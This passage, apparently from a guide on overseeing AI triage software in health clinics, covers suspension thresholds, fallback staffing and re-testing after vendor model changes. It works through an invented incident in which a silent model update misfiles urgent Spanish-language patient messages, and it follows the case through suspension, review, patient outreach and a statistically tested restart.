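| The software puts an urgent message in the routine pile | One case without harm | One case that may have caused harm, or three in a week |
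| The software misfiles planted urgent messages | 2 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| The vendor changes the model | With notice | Without notice |

The numbers are judgements, and another clinic could reasonably choose different ones. The choice of numbers matters less than the committee setting them before launch, because a manager who has praised the software to the board will be tempted to explain away a month of bad results.

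*Beyond accuracy* (2026) recommends recording who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. The software's owner, who can suspend it, also needs instructions for switching it off and a deputy to cover absences. Both people should have tried switching it off.

The clinics also need a staffed fallback, or nobody will be willing to use the switch. If patients send 240 messages a day and a nurse needs two minutes to sort each one, the fallback takes eight hours of nursing time a day. Turning the software off for half a day every few months would test the fallback and give the nurses practice.

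### When the vendor changes the system

After an update, an organisation may be using a system that its committee never approved, as happened with the eating disorder chatbot Tessa. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance recommends a channel for vendors to tell hospitals about changes that might require an unplanned check. Some vendors will forget to report changes, so the hospital should also run the same test cases every week and compare the answers.

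A language model can give two different answers to the same case even when nobody has changed it. Running the old version twice on the same cases shows how much of the difference between the old and new versions is ordinary variation. The hospital can ask the vendor for a "pinned" version, which doesn't change until the hospital agrees to an update. Security fixes may have to be installed immediately and tested the same day.

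An update can fix errors for one group and create them for another, so comparing average accuracy before and after isn't enough. An update can also change which cases reach reviewers.

### An incident from first complaint to restart

In this invented example, the vendor of the message-sorting software replaces its model on Monday 4 May without telling the clinics. On Thursday 14 May, a woman phones to say that her mother wrote in Spanish on Tuesday about being short of breath. A nurse has only just read the message, and the mother is now in hospital.

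The receptionist passes the complaint to the software's owner. Because the software may have caused harm, the owner suspends it within half an hour, without asking the manager who bought it. Two nurses start reading every new message in order of arrival, while others go through the unread messages in the routine pile.

The monitoring figures had looked normal, with nurses moving about 2% of the urgent pile to routine, as usual. But the override rate couldn't show the dangerous errors, because those were in the routine pile, which nobody read for up to two days.

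Since 4 May, the software has put 1,700 messages in the routine pile, 300 of them in Spanish. The nurses re-read all 300 and find 15 urgent ones, including the mother's. They also check 200 of the other 1,400 at random and find one urgent message. At that rate there would be about seven urgent messages among the 1,400, but there could plausibly be as many as 33. The owner decides a sample isn't good enough and has the nurses read the remaining 1,200. This takes 40 hours, and they find five more.

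A nurse phones each of the 21 patients or their families as soon as she finds the message. She asks how the patient is, arranges care if necessary, explains the mistake and tells them how to complain. The owner sends the vendor examples with the patients' details removed and asks it to warn its other customers. She informs the board and reports the case to a patient safety organisation. If the software is a regulated medical device, she also reports the case to the FDA.

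The vendor confirms the change on 18 May and restores the old model. By then the committee has decided that the software can restart only if a test shows, with 95% confidence, that it misfiles no more than 5% of urgent messages in Spanish. In a test with 100 such messages, it misfiles one. At that confidence level, the true rate could be as high as 4.7%, so the software narrowly passes. It then runs silently for a week while nurses continue to read every message.

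The suspension and the search for misfiled messages take about 150 hours of nursing time. Before the clinics restart the software on 1 June, the owner phones the daughter to tell her what went wrong and what the clinics have changed. For the first month after the restart, a nurse also reads every Spanish message on the day it arrives, which takes a little over an hour a day. The vendor has agreed to give two weeks' notice of any new model, and the weekly test set now includes Spanish messages.
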